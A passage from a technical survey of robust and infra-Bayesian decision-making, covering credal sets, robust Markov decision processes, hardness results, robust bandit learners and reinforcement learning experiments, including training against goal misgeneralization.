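| Ordinary maxmin, doesn't look ahead | Accepts, then wants to refuse | No | Drops its plan after seeing it |
| Rectangular set | Refuses from the start | No | Never adopts the plan |
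| Consistent planning | Refuses unless it can commit in advance | Yes | Tries not to see it |
| Hanany and Klibanoff, or infra-Bayesian | Accepts throughout | No | Sees it and carries on |

The last two agents have a good reason to carry on, because doing so is worth 4 points under every distribution. But the user may have been telling them to stop. Someone who wants an agent to hold back whenever it can't understand a person would prefer the rectangular set, even though an agent using it loses those 4 points. All the agents in the table follow the user's advice if they know they read it correctly at least 80% of the time, so clear communication matters more here than the choice of update rule.

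An infra-Bayesian agent can still be cautious. If the bookmaker offers it a bet on heads and could never have offered one on tails, it refuses, just as an ordinary maxmin agent would. It accepts the bet only when possible gains in another branch offset the possible losses in this one. To predict whether it will accept a risky offer, its operators would therefore need to know which other offers it thought it might receive and how it would have responded to them.

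## The cost of learning and computing with sets

An infra-Bayesian agent finds its plan by comparing complete policies. Even a robot that chooses between two actions in each of 30 places has about a billion fixed policies, not counting those that depend on what it has seen. A single-prior agent that knows how its world works has just as many policies, but it can usually avoid comparing them all by planning backwards, one step at a time. Whether an agent with a set of probabilities can also plan backwards depends on the shape of the set.

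### Planning one step at a time

In a Markov decision process, the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. An agent that knows these chances can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the chances lie in some set, and it looks for the policy with the best worst case. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, adapted backward planning to this problem. Their robust Bellman equation is

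$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, $P_{s,a}$ is the set of possible distributions over the next state $s'$ after action $a$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If each set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

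Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 5 and 0, with estimated probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving out the immediate reward and the discount, the action is worth 7 + 1 + 0 = 8. If the true probabilities can differ from the estimates by a total of up to 0.2, the worst case moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the value falls to 7. A robust agent would therefore prefer a different action with a certain value of 7.5, while an agent that trusted the estimates would prefer the original action.

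For sets of this kind, the extra work is small. The computer sorts the next states by value and moves probability from the top of the list to the bottom. It does this for every state and action, then repeats the sweep with the new values. As Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, as in ordinary planning. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 50 sweeps reduce the error to at most about half a percent of its starting value.

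The equation takes a separate worst case for every state and action. This is correct only if the set is rectangular, which is also the property that keeps an agent's plans consistent. Under a looser version of rectangularity, the worst cases for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. Planning is still tractable if the set is convex, but the best policy may have to choose actions at random. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt{3} - 1$, or about 73%.

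### What the shortcut leaves out

Suppose a delivery robot's route passes through ten corridors. The robot earns 1 point for each corridor, and it knows that at most one has a spill, which would make it lose 5 points. The route's worst case is 10 − 5 = 5 points, so the robot should go. A rectangular set can't represent the limit of one spill, because it allows a spill in every corridor at once. The worst case then becomes 10 − 50 = −40 points, and the robot stays where it is.

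Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, make the same complaint geometrically. If large errors in many places at once are unlikely, the plausible models form something like a ball around the estimate, and the smallest rectangular set that contains the ball is a box. In ten dimensions, the ball fills about 0.25% of the box. A maxmin agent considers only the worst point, so volume isn't quite the right measure, but the worst point is also worse in the box. If each unit of error in each of 100 parameters lowers the agent's score by 1 point, the agent loses 100 points at the worst corner of a box that allows errors of up to 1 in each parameter, and 10 points at the worst point in a ball of radius 1.

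Sometimes a designer can avoid the problem by adding information to the state. If the robot's state includes the number of spills it has met, the set can allow a spill when that number is 0 and forbid one when it is 1. The set is then rectangular again, and the route is worth 5 points. This works because the robot needs to remember only one small number. More complex connections between states need more memory, which can make the number of states unmanageable.

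Rectangular sets can also leave the agent with no reason to learn. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one of which always gives 1 point and the other nothing, and the agent will press 100 times. If it presses at random every time, it expects 50 points. If it presses at random once and then uses what it saw, it expects 99.5, whichever button is the good one. But if the set also includes a machine on which each button gives a point half the time, no policy can guarantee an expected score above 50, so the agent has no reason to use what it saw on its first press.

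The added machine differs from a mixture of the first two. A mixture is like choosing between them with a single coin toss before the first press, whose result the agent can discover, while the added machine is like tossing the coin again at every press. The standard theory of rectangular sets usually mixes transition probabilities in this second way, and then a policy that ignores history is always among the best. An agent can still collect data, narrow its set and plan again, but its planning gives actions no extra value for helping it learn.

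### Where planning becomes hard

Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst case of a fixed policy can be intractable. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that the problem is NP-hard for general convex sets, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size), and most computer scientists think none exists. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard if the set can have any shape.

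Grand-Clément illustrates the difficulty by adapting a proof by Joel Goh and colleagues. In the example, a parcel rides conveyor belts between $n$ rooms and earns a point whenever it is in the depot, which is one of the rooms. There are no decisions to make. The corridors are known, but the probabilities of the parcel taking each one are not, except that the probabilities of leaving each room add up to 1, as do the probabilities of arriving in it. The worst routing keeps the parcel away from the depot for as long as possible. The lowest conceivable value is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which occurs only if the parcel visits every other room exactly once before it returns. Checking whether the worst case is that bad therefore requires deciding whether such a tour exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

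The rule about arrivals makes this hard because it connects the rooms. A rectangular set would leave out that rule, and a computer could then quickly find the worst case, in which the parcel might go back and forth between two rooms forever.

Grand-Clément also proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discount and starting point only if the set, with its mixtures included, is rectangular. So no more flexible type of set always allows the same shortcut. The shortcut may still work in special cases, and recent work has found the boundary of those cases to be quite irregular.

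One candidate is a set in which every transition is a known blend of a few unknown ingredients. For instance, the same unknown weather might affect every road. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, planning is tractable, because the designer can add a state for each ingredient and make the set rectangular. If rewards also depend on where the agent ends up, Grand-Clément shows that even one unknown ingredient makes it NP-hard to evaluate a policy. (ChatGPT found the proof.)

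Kumar and colleagues studied sets that are balls around the estimated probabilities, and they give a method for finding the worst model in such a ball. The older hardness proof doesn't apply to balls, they note, because it needs sets with many flat faces. They call the problem "potentially tractable", and the hedge is fair because a problem can still be hard when one proof of its hardness doesn't apply. They also assume that the ball is small enough for every point in it to be a valid set of probabilities. If the estimate gives some event a probability of 0, no ball meets this condition, because a small move in the wrong direction makes that probability negative. So the method doesn't directly cover unseen events whose probability the agent estimates as zero, which is where a cautious designer would most want a wide set.

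### Learning which set is right

So far the agent has known its set. In a robust bandit, it has to learn which of several sets describes the world. A bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, in which each round starts afresh. Kosoy and Pathak define the robust version as follows. Each hypothesis $h$ assigns a credal set $h(x)$ to every arm $x$. One hypothesis, $h^*$, is true. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks an arm $x_t$, an adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$, and the learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from it and gets the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$. The best reward that a learner who knew $h^*$ could guarantee in a round is

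$$V^* = \max_x\ \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)],$$

and the learner's regret is the amount by which it falls short of this over all the rounds:

$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big].$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the idea with the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of people who go out and the average traffic on the third road stay the same from day to day, but the city doesn't know either average. How people divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights, so each hypothesis specifies the two averages but not how people divide.

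Suppose 1,000 people go out, 500 use the third road, and each light has a two-minute cycle. If every light is red for one minute and green for one minute, drivers wait a total of 30,000 seconds, however they divide between the beach and the cinema. If the city cuts the red light on the beach road to 30 seconds and lengthens the one on the cinema road to 90, the total is 22,500 seconds when everyone goes to the beach and 52,500 when everyone goes to the cinema. Equal lights therefore give the best guarantee possible with a two-minute cycle.

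### What low regret promises

In this example, a learner with low regret ends up with an average wait of at most about 30,000 seconds a day. It can do so without an accurate model of where people go, and even if their habits change daily in response to the lights. A single-prior learner with a fixed prediction for each arm has no such guarantee.

But if everyone goes to the beach every day, the learner can have low regret against this hypothesis without noticing and bringing the wait down to 22,500. Researchers on adversarial bandits often compare the learner with the best single arm in hindsight, a stricter standard that would require this. Appel and Kosoy (2025) don't use that standard in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* because, when each round is itself a sequence of decisions, regret measured that way grows exponentially with the length of the sequence in some problems.

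The weaker standard is less weak than it sounds, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the learner also considers the hypothesis that everyone goes to the beach. If that is also true, it guarantees a better result, and a learner with low regret under every hypothesis must come close to that result. Appel and Kosoy note that such a learner does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or better. Designers can therefore include both vague and precise hypotheses. The learner benefits if a precise one is true, and still gets what a vague one guarantees if only that one is true. The theory still assumes realizability, though in a much weaker form, because it gives no guarantee if none of the hypotheses is true.

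Low regret also limits only the total shortfall across rounds and guarantees little about any particular round. These learners are optimistic in a sense. They work out the worst case for each hypothesis, but then act on whichever hypothesis still allowed by the evidence has the best worst case. If that hypothesis turns out to be wrong, they have learned something. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead plans for the worst of its plausible models.

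Optimism makes sense for traffic lights, where a bad day wastes some time and the next day starts afresh. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts the doses of several drugs every month. An optimistic learner in that role might try a combination because it could turn out to guarantee good results. A regret bound counts a serious reaction as a loss in one round. It can't represent a patient's death, because the next round would start as usual. Anyone who wants to use these results for safety therefore needs a separate reason to think the agent's early mistakes will be tolerable.

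### How much data it takes

Kosoy's learner keeps a list of the hypotheses that are consistent with the evidence so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome would narrow the list substantially, drops the hypotheses that don't fit, and starts again. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a factor that depends on the problem and includes the square of the number of unknown parameters. After a million rounds, the regret is on the order of 1,000 times that factor.

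The proof requires each hypothesis to fix certain averages exactly, as the traffic hypotheses do. Kosoy reports that simple cases often have poor regret bounds if the hypotheses are inequalities about the average reward, such as "this arm earns at least 0.9". This is a serious limitation, because safety engineers would often like to make such statements.

Appel and Kosoy developed a general theory of which classes of hypotheses a learner can learn at this sort of rate. For the linear problems that Kosoy had studied, they replaced the square of the number of parameters with the number itself. They also covered agents that move between states in repeated episodes. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, their bound on regret is of order

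$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was $H^2 (S A T^2)^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once $T$ exceeds $S^7 A / H^6$. With 20 states, four actions and ten steps, that takes about 5,000 episodes. With 100 states, it takes 400 million. And these results count only how much experience the learner needs. Appel and Kosoy don't offer an efficient way to compute what it should do, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

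### A learner that runs in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time learner for a sizeable class of robust bandits. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm to the average outcome:

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0.$$

The learner doesn't know the matrices $B$ and $C$ or the vector $d$. If there are fewer equations than outcome coordinates, the equations leave part of $y$ undetermined, and the adversary controls that part. The set of solutions must also pass through the inside of the outcome ball, because if it only touches the edge, a tiny error in the equations could change the worst case a lot.

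All the pairs of arms and average outcomes that the true hypothesis allows lie on one flat surface in a space of higher dimension. The simpler version of the algorithm approximates this surface from the inside, with an ellipsoid that starts tiny and grows:

1. If the ellipsoid contains no possible outcome for some arm, the learner plays that arm to find out more.
2. Otherwise it plays the arm with the best worst case among the outcomes in the ellipsoid. Because the ellipsoid leaves out bad outcomes that the learner hasn't seen yet, this worst case tends to be too optimistic.
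3. It plays the same arm $n$ times and averages the outcomes, which reduces the random error to about $1/\sqrt{n}$.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid to include it. If not, the outcomes were about as good as the learner had expected, so it lost little.

Every stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about $\log n$ of them. The learner may never discover the whole surface, but a direction that the adversary never uses can't add to its regret. Setting $n$ to $T^{2/3}$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 after a million rounds.

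The better version replaces the hard boundary with a penalty that rises with distance from the centre of the ellipsoid. It checks the average after every outcome and abandons an arm as soon as the results are surprising enough. This lowers regret to order $\sqrt{T}$, or about 1,000 after a million rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. No learner can beat that rate, because it is already the best possible for ordinary linear bandits, a special case in which each hypothesis predicts a precise average reward for each arm. In this class of problems, ambiguity doesn't slow learning by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

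Choosing an arm is the computationally hard step, because the learner has to find the arm that maximises a quantity that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak turn the minimum into an equivalent maximum, which leaves a single maximisation with a small, fixed number of quadratic constraints. A known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. This shows that learning with credal sets isn't always intractable, though the learner may still be slow in practice.

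### How little it takes to break it

Kosoy and Pathak then show that slight generalisations make the problem NP-hard. One replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the space of probability distributions over a finite list. This is worrying because a list of possible outcomes, such as "crash", "delay" and "success", is one of the most natural ways to describe what might happen.

Another is to replace the ball of arms with a cube, as when an agent sets 30 dials, each anywhere between −1 and 1. Kosoy and Pathak construct a problem in which the best arm sets every dial to either −1 or 1, splitting the dials into two groups. Certain pairs of dials are linked, and the guaranteed reward rises with the number of linked pairs that the split separates. Finding the split that separates the most linked pairs is NP-hard, and there are about a billion ways to set 30 dials to −1 or 1. If the agent knew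 a precise linear formula for the average reward, it could set each dial to whichever end gave the higher reward. The problem is hard here because the agent must consider the worst case over the credal set.

In both examples, finding the best arm is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. In a third construction, which can be described using people, planning is easy but learning is hard. Under each hypothesis, a secret group of $k$ people all know one another, and any other pair may or may not. Each round, the learner names $k$ people, sees a complete list of who knows whom, and receives as its reward the fraction of pairs in its group who know each other. A learner who knew the secret group would name it. But the adversary can show the same list every round, and a learner with low regret would then have to find $k$ people on it who all know one another, which is NP-hard.

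These results concern the hardest instances, and real problems may be easier. Problems with only a short list of arms are also a large exception, because the agent can use Exp3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits that runs quickly and has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ whatever the credal sets are. This regret is measured against the best single arm in hindsight, which earns at least as much as the arm with the best guarantee. So for repeated choices among a few actions, an agent can get the guarantee of a robust bandit learner without representing credal sets.

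### The price of a single prior

A fair assessment of these difficulties would compare them with those of using a single prior. Evaluating a policy is NP-hard with a general credal set, while an agent that knows its environment's transition probabilities exactly can do it by solving a system of linear equations. But that agent needs neither a prior nor a set, so its case doesn't show how much harder sets are to use than a single prior.

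The more relevant comparison is with an agent that is unsure which model is true and holds a single prior over several. Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy for such an agent is intractable in general, even with only two models. The best action can depend on the agent's whole history, and with two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps. Planning for the worst of the two models has the same difficulty, because the best policy may also depend on the whole history.

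Planning with a rectangular set takes comparatively little computation. An agent that uses one can plan faster than an exact Bayesian agent with two models, but only because it assumes the worst case can change at every step, so it never plans to learn. Planning to learn requires much of the computation, no matter how the agent represents its uncertainty.

Sets may also reduce computation, because a hypothesis can leave some things unspecified. Appel and Kosoy describe a household robot that can predict its own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well, but not what people will do. Leaving people's behaviour unspecified could make the robot's hypotheses much smaller. However, the robot must then find the worst thing people could do, which may also be hard.

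In universal artificial intelligence, the theory of agents with unlimited computing power, a small credal set appears even when nobody deliberately adds one. The theory's ideal agent, AIXI, mixes the predictions of all programs of a certain kind. Some of these programs run forever without finishing a prediction, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. One tradition interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance, so that the mixture represents a set of distributions.

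Suppose the programs assign probability 0.5 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0, with 0.2 missing. If the missing part could go to either reward, the expected reward lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and a maxmin agent uses 0.5. An agent that treated the missing part as a chance of death, with reward 0, would also get 0.5. The two readings give different values if rewards can be negative. If the worst possible reward is −1, the maxmin agent's value drops to 0.3, while the other agent's stays at 0.5 because death still has reward 0.

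The worst-case reading also has a computational advantage. A computer can approximate AIXI's probabilities by running the programs for longer, and the probabilities it has found so far can only go up. If rewards are never negative, the worst-case value can only go up too. By contrast, rescaling the known probabilities to add up to 1 gives an estimate of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, which can later fall. If another program raises the probability of the zero reward from 0.3 to 0.4, the estimate becomes 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The agent still can't tell how much further the worst-case value will rise, so it can't be certain which action is best. Ignorance about the missing probability therefore doesn't make this kind of AIXI any less computable, though AIXI was already uncomputable.

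### What approximations give up

Practical agents have to approximate, whether they use a single probability distribution or a set of them. For agents that use sets, it matters most whether the approximate set is too large or too small.

If a rectangular set contains the real one, the worst case calculated from it can be too pessimistic but not too optimistic, so it is still a safe guarantee. If a set built from data contains the true probabilities 95% of the time, then at least 95% of the time the chosen policy's expected reward will be no lower than the agent calculated. Enlarging the set preserves this guarantee, but it can lead to overly cautious choices, such as the robot's refusal to enter the corridors.

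An ensemble of neural networks usually errs in the other direction. The lowest value predicted by any of ten networks can't be below the true minimum over a credal set that contains all ten predictions, and it may be much higher. If the delivery robot's networks estimate the chance of slipping on an unfamiliar floor at 10%, 11% and 13%, the robot calculates a worst-case value just above zero and crosses, even if the evidence allows a chance as high as 40%.

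Searching for the worst model step by step has the same weakness, because the search may stop at a model that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst in the set. Kumar and colleagues point out that a popular method for improving robust policies is guaranteed to work only if it is given the worst-case model at each step, and finding that model is NP-hard. An agent that relies on an incomplete search will underestimate how bad the worst case is, and is most likely to do so when its set is large and complicated.

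## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues released the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. They limited the computation by giving the agent problems with a few possible outcomes and no states to plan through, and by storing only the corner points of its set of probabilities. As a first check, they gave the agent a set with one member, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four simple bandit problems, as the theory predicts.

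### A trap on the better arm

In the main experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Each run takes place in either a safe world or a risky one. In a risky world, the arm that gives a point more often also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points.

The infra-Bayesian agent initially gives each arm an equal chance of being the better one. It does not assign a probability to the world being risky, and judges each arm by the lower of its expected values in the two kinds of world. Aryal and colleagues compared it with single-prior agents that do assign a probability to risky worlds. Some are greedy and pick the arm with the highest expected reward. Others use Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weight and picks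 the best arm under that hypothesis. The table shows regret relative to the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
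| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent has a catastrophe rate of 0.04, compared with 0.65 for a greedy agent that gives risky worlds a probability of 1%. But a greedy agent that gives them a probability of 99% gets exactly the same results as the infra-Bayesian agent.

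The experiment includes no prior between these extremes, but the table contains enough information to work out what one would do. In the mostly risky worlds, the regrets come in steps of 9.6, so each pull of the trap arm must cost 9.6 points on average compared with the other arm. The trap arm pays 0.4 more when nothing goes wrong, so the trap itself must cost 10 points per pull on average, which means a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Now take a single-prior agent that knows which arm pays more and gives risky worlds a probability of $q$. It expects

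$$0.7 - 0.01 \times 1000 \times q = 0.7 - 10q$$

from the better-paying arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better-paying arm once $q$ is above 0.04. A prior of 5% leads to the same choice as one of 50% or 99%. The infra-Bayesian agent does much better only than agents that think risky worlds are rarer than 1 in 25, when in fact 99 in 100 worlds are risky.

When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is 39.6, against 0.4 for the greedy agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 points of regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent pulled that arm 99 times out of 100 in the median run. It could not learn that the better arm was safe, because pulling one arm gives no evidence about a trap on the other. By a rough calculation, a greedy agent that knows which arm gives more reward scores about 64 points per run when most worlds are safe, even after subtracting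 the rare catastrophes, and the infra-Bayesian agent scores about 30. Someone who still prefers the cautious agent probably thinks a catastrophe is worse than losing 1,000 points, and could build that into a single-prior agent by raising the penalty.

The set in this experiment is explicit. The truth is always in it and always among the single-prior agents' hypotheses, so the experiment tests what happens when an agent gives the truth too little weight. Aryal and colleagues' main argument for infra-Bayesian agents is about a different problem, in which the agent's hypotheses don't include the truth.

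### Odds that keep changing

In another of Aryal and colleagues' bandits, the arms' payout rates can change every round, perhaps because an adversary sets them. The first arm's rate always stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 points. It would keep pulling that arm even if the first had paid better for a hundred rounds, because an adversary could lower the first arm's rate as soon as the agent switched.

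Each single-prior agent in this comparison is certain of one corner of the range. An agent that is sure the rates are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first arm, and if the rates are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 points per round. The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues point out that an agent with a uniform prior over the range would also pull the second arm, because it expects 0.5 from the first and 0.6 from the second. As they argue, a Bayesian can't determine which prior to use from the intervals alone, but the most obvious prior works as well as the set does here.

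They also tested the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem. An open box always holds $1, and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only the closed box. When the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, the agent took only the closed box, which is the best policy in that range. This tests whether the agent can account for being predicted. It provides little evidence about how the agent handles ambiguity, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

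### Robots that become heavier

There is much more evidence about neural networks that control simulated robots. A typical experiment trains a network to make a robot walk, then changes the robot's mass or the floor's friction and measures how much reward it still earns. Ordinary training keeps the simulator's settings fixed, domain randomisation varies them at random, and adversarial training adds a second agent that learns to disturb the first.

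*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) starts from an explicit set of probability distributions. If $\hat{p}$ is the simulator's distribution over the next state, the set contains every distribution $p$ with $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p}) \le \varepsilon$. Suppose the simulator gives an action a 50% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and a 50% chance of leading to one worth 0, for an expected value of 5. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the worst distribution in the set lowers the chance of the good state to 28% and the action's expected value to 2.8.

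Searching through all these distributions would be slow, so Kim and Sreenath use an equivalent formula:

$$\min_{p}\ E_p[V] \;=\; \max_{\eta > 0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log E_{\hat{p}}\!\left[e^{-\eta V}\right] - \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right\}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the next state. The right-hand side needs only the simulator's own distribution and a single number, $\eta$, which sets how much extra weight bad outcomes get. A second network learns to predict the best $\eta$. The method also trains on several simulators with different physical settings and gives more weight to those where the robot does badly.

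In Kim and Sreenath's tests, the performance of ordinarily trained robots collapsed outside the range of settings used in training. Domain randomisation slowed the decline. Training against an adversary was unstable, and an older method that concentrates on the worst simulators was too conservative. Kim and Sreenath's own method did better than these methods without losing performance in familiar conditions.

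However, the set they start from never includes an event that the simulator can't produce, no matter how large $\varepsilon$ is, because the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p})$ is infinite if $p$ allows something that $\hat{p}$ rules out. A cautious designer would most want the set to cover such events. (CreWare, the credal classifier, measures the divergence in the other direction, so its sets can include outcomes that it has never seen.) Good results outside the training range must come from something else, probably a policy that leaves larger margins for error.

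Other recent papers also report that robust methods lose little performance in familiar conditions. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested its method on five simulated control tasks. In the unchanged environments, the method learned at least as quickly as the alternatives, and its final scores were as high or higher. When the physics changed, it again did at least as well, except with a much heavier cart, where its performance fell along with that of most of the others.

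*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) uses two tests on four control tasks. One removes the adversary and changes the robot's mass or the friction. The other freezes the trained robot and trains a new adversary to exploit its weaknesses. The second test is harder because the robot has had no chance to adapt to the new adversary. The paper reports strong performance under disturbances beyond those in training. The method's set of probabilities is defined only implicitly, by what the training adversary can do, and a change of mass may well fall outside it.

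Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the changes they test it on. To avoid this, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a common benchmark of more than 60 tasks. It can change what an agent observes, the actions it takes or the environment itself, for example by lengthening a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. A language model can also choose the changes. Gu and colleagues found that both ordinary and robust algorithms often did badly on the harder tasks, even with only one kind of change.

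Worst-case training seems to help robots cope with heavier bodies and slippery floors, with little loss of performance in normal conditions, but the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of change. The experiments also measure only reward, and the robots have nobody to ask for help.

### Training against regret

An agent can also remain competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

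In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three maze games to test a remedy for goal misgeneralization. In one, a mouse earns a point for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training but can be anywhere in the test levels. If the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training levels, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1% of the average reward. That loss is so small that training may never correct the behavior.

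Their remedy is to train the mouse against an adversary that looks for levels with high regret, where the mouse scores far below the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary collects such levels and makes the mouse practise on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum will score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average on any mixture of levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee gets weaker.

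In the cheese game, ordinary training on randomly chosen levels worked only when at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower rates. The best version edited its hardest levels to make similar ones and used an algorithm to calculate each level's best possible score. It performed well in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the right goal from the wrong one.

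Designers can't usually calculate the best possible score, and their estimates can be wrong. In the third game, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training levels have few keys and many chests, and test levels have the reverse, so a mouse that overvalues keys wastes time in test levels collecting ones it can't use. The editing method estimated the best score for a level from the highest score the mouse had ever reached there. High scores were hard to reach by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimates were too low and made the mouse's regret look small. With these estimates, regret-based training did worse than ordinary training.

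Regret-based training didn't reduce performance in familiar levels, where every method scored well. It took about twice as long as ordinary training, or 80 minutes instead of 40 in the cheese game. Longer ordinary training doesn't seem to be a good substitute. In the second game, where the cheese normally lies on a dish, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training gave less protection than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

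The set here consists of the levels that the adversary can produce, and it has to include the test levels. When every training level had the cheese in the corner, the remedy worked if the adversary could move the cheese and failed if it couldn't. The designers must also be able to reward the mouse correctly in unusual levels, so they need to know what they want the mouse to do even in levels they never thought of.

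Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried the maxmin rule. They kept the same training methods but had the adversary look for levels where the mouse scored lowest. Mice trained this way did badly everywhere, including in familiar levels. In the cheese game, the cheese was walled off in about 80% of the adversary's levels, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. Every policy scores zero in such levels, so the mouse could learn nothing from them.

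This is the paralysis objection in practice. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids the problem, because no mouse can score above zero in an impossible level, so its regret there is zero. Removing the impossible levels might also make maxmin work, at least in this game, though a designer can't always tell which situations are impossible. With the experiment's discount, the best possible score in any solvable maze is at least about 0.88, so a mouse that ignored the cheese would fall far short of the best achievable worst-case score.

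These results support minimax regret for training an agent, which is separate from how the agent chooses once it is in use. The trained mouse is an ordinary network with no set of probabilities. It never hesitates or asks for help, and the experiments measure only its score.

### Learning from records

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent plans from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. It can easily overrate actions that the records barely cover. A common safeguard is to train several models of the environment on the same records and penalise actions for which the models' predictions differ. Two well-known methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, work roughly like this. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the models' uncertainty, and MOReL ends the simulated run with a low reward when the agent reaches a poorly understood situation.

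This approximates maxmin, with the set determined by where the models disagree. Kim and Sreenath warn that a finite collection of models can miss the worst case, which may lie between them. The models may also agree when they shouldn't. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* tested credal classifiers, several of them built from ensembles, on increasingly corrupted images of blood cells. As accuracy fell sharply, the ensembles' sets widened only slightly. An offline agent relying on this kind of disagreement would get only a weak warning.

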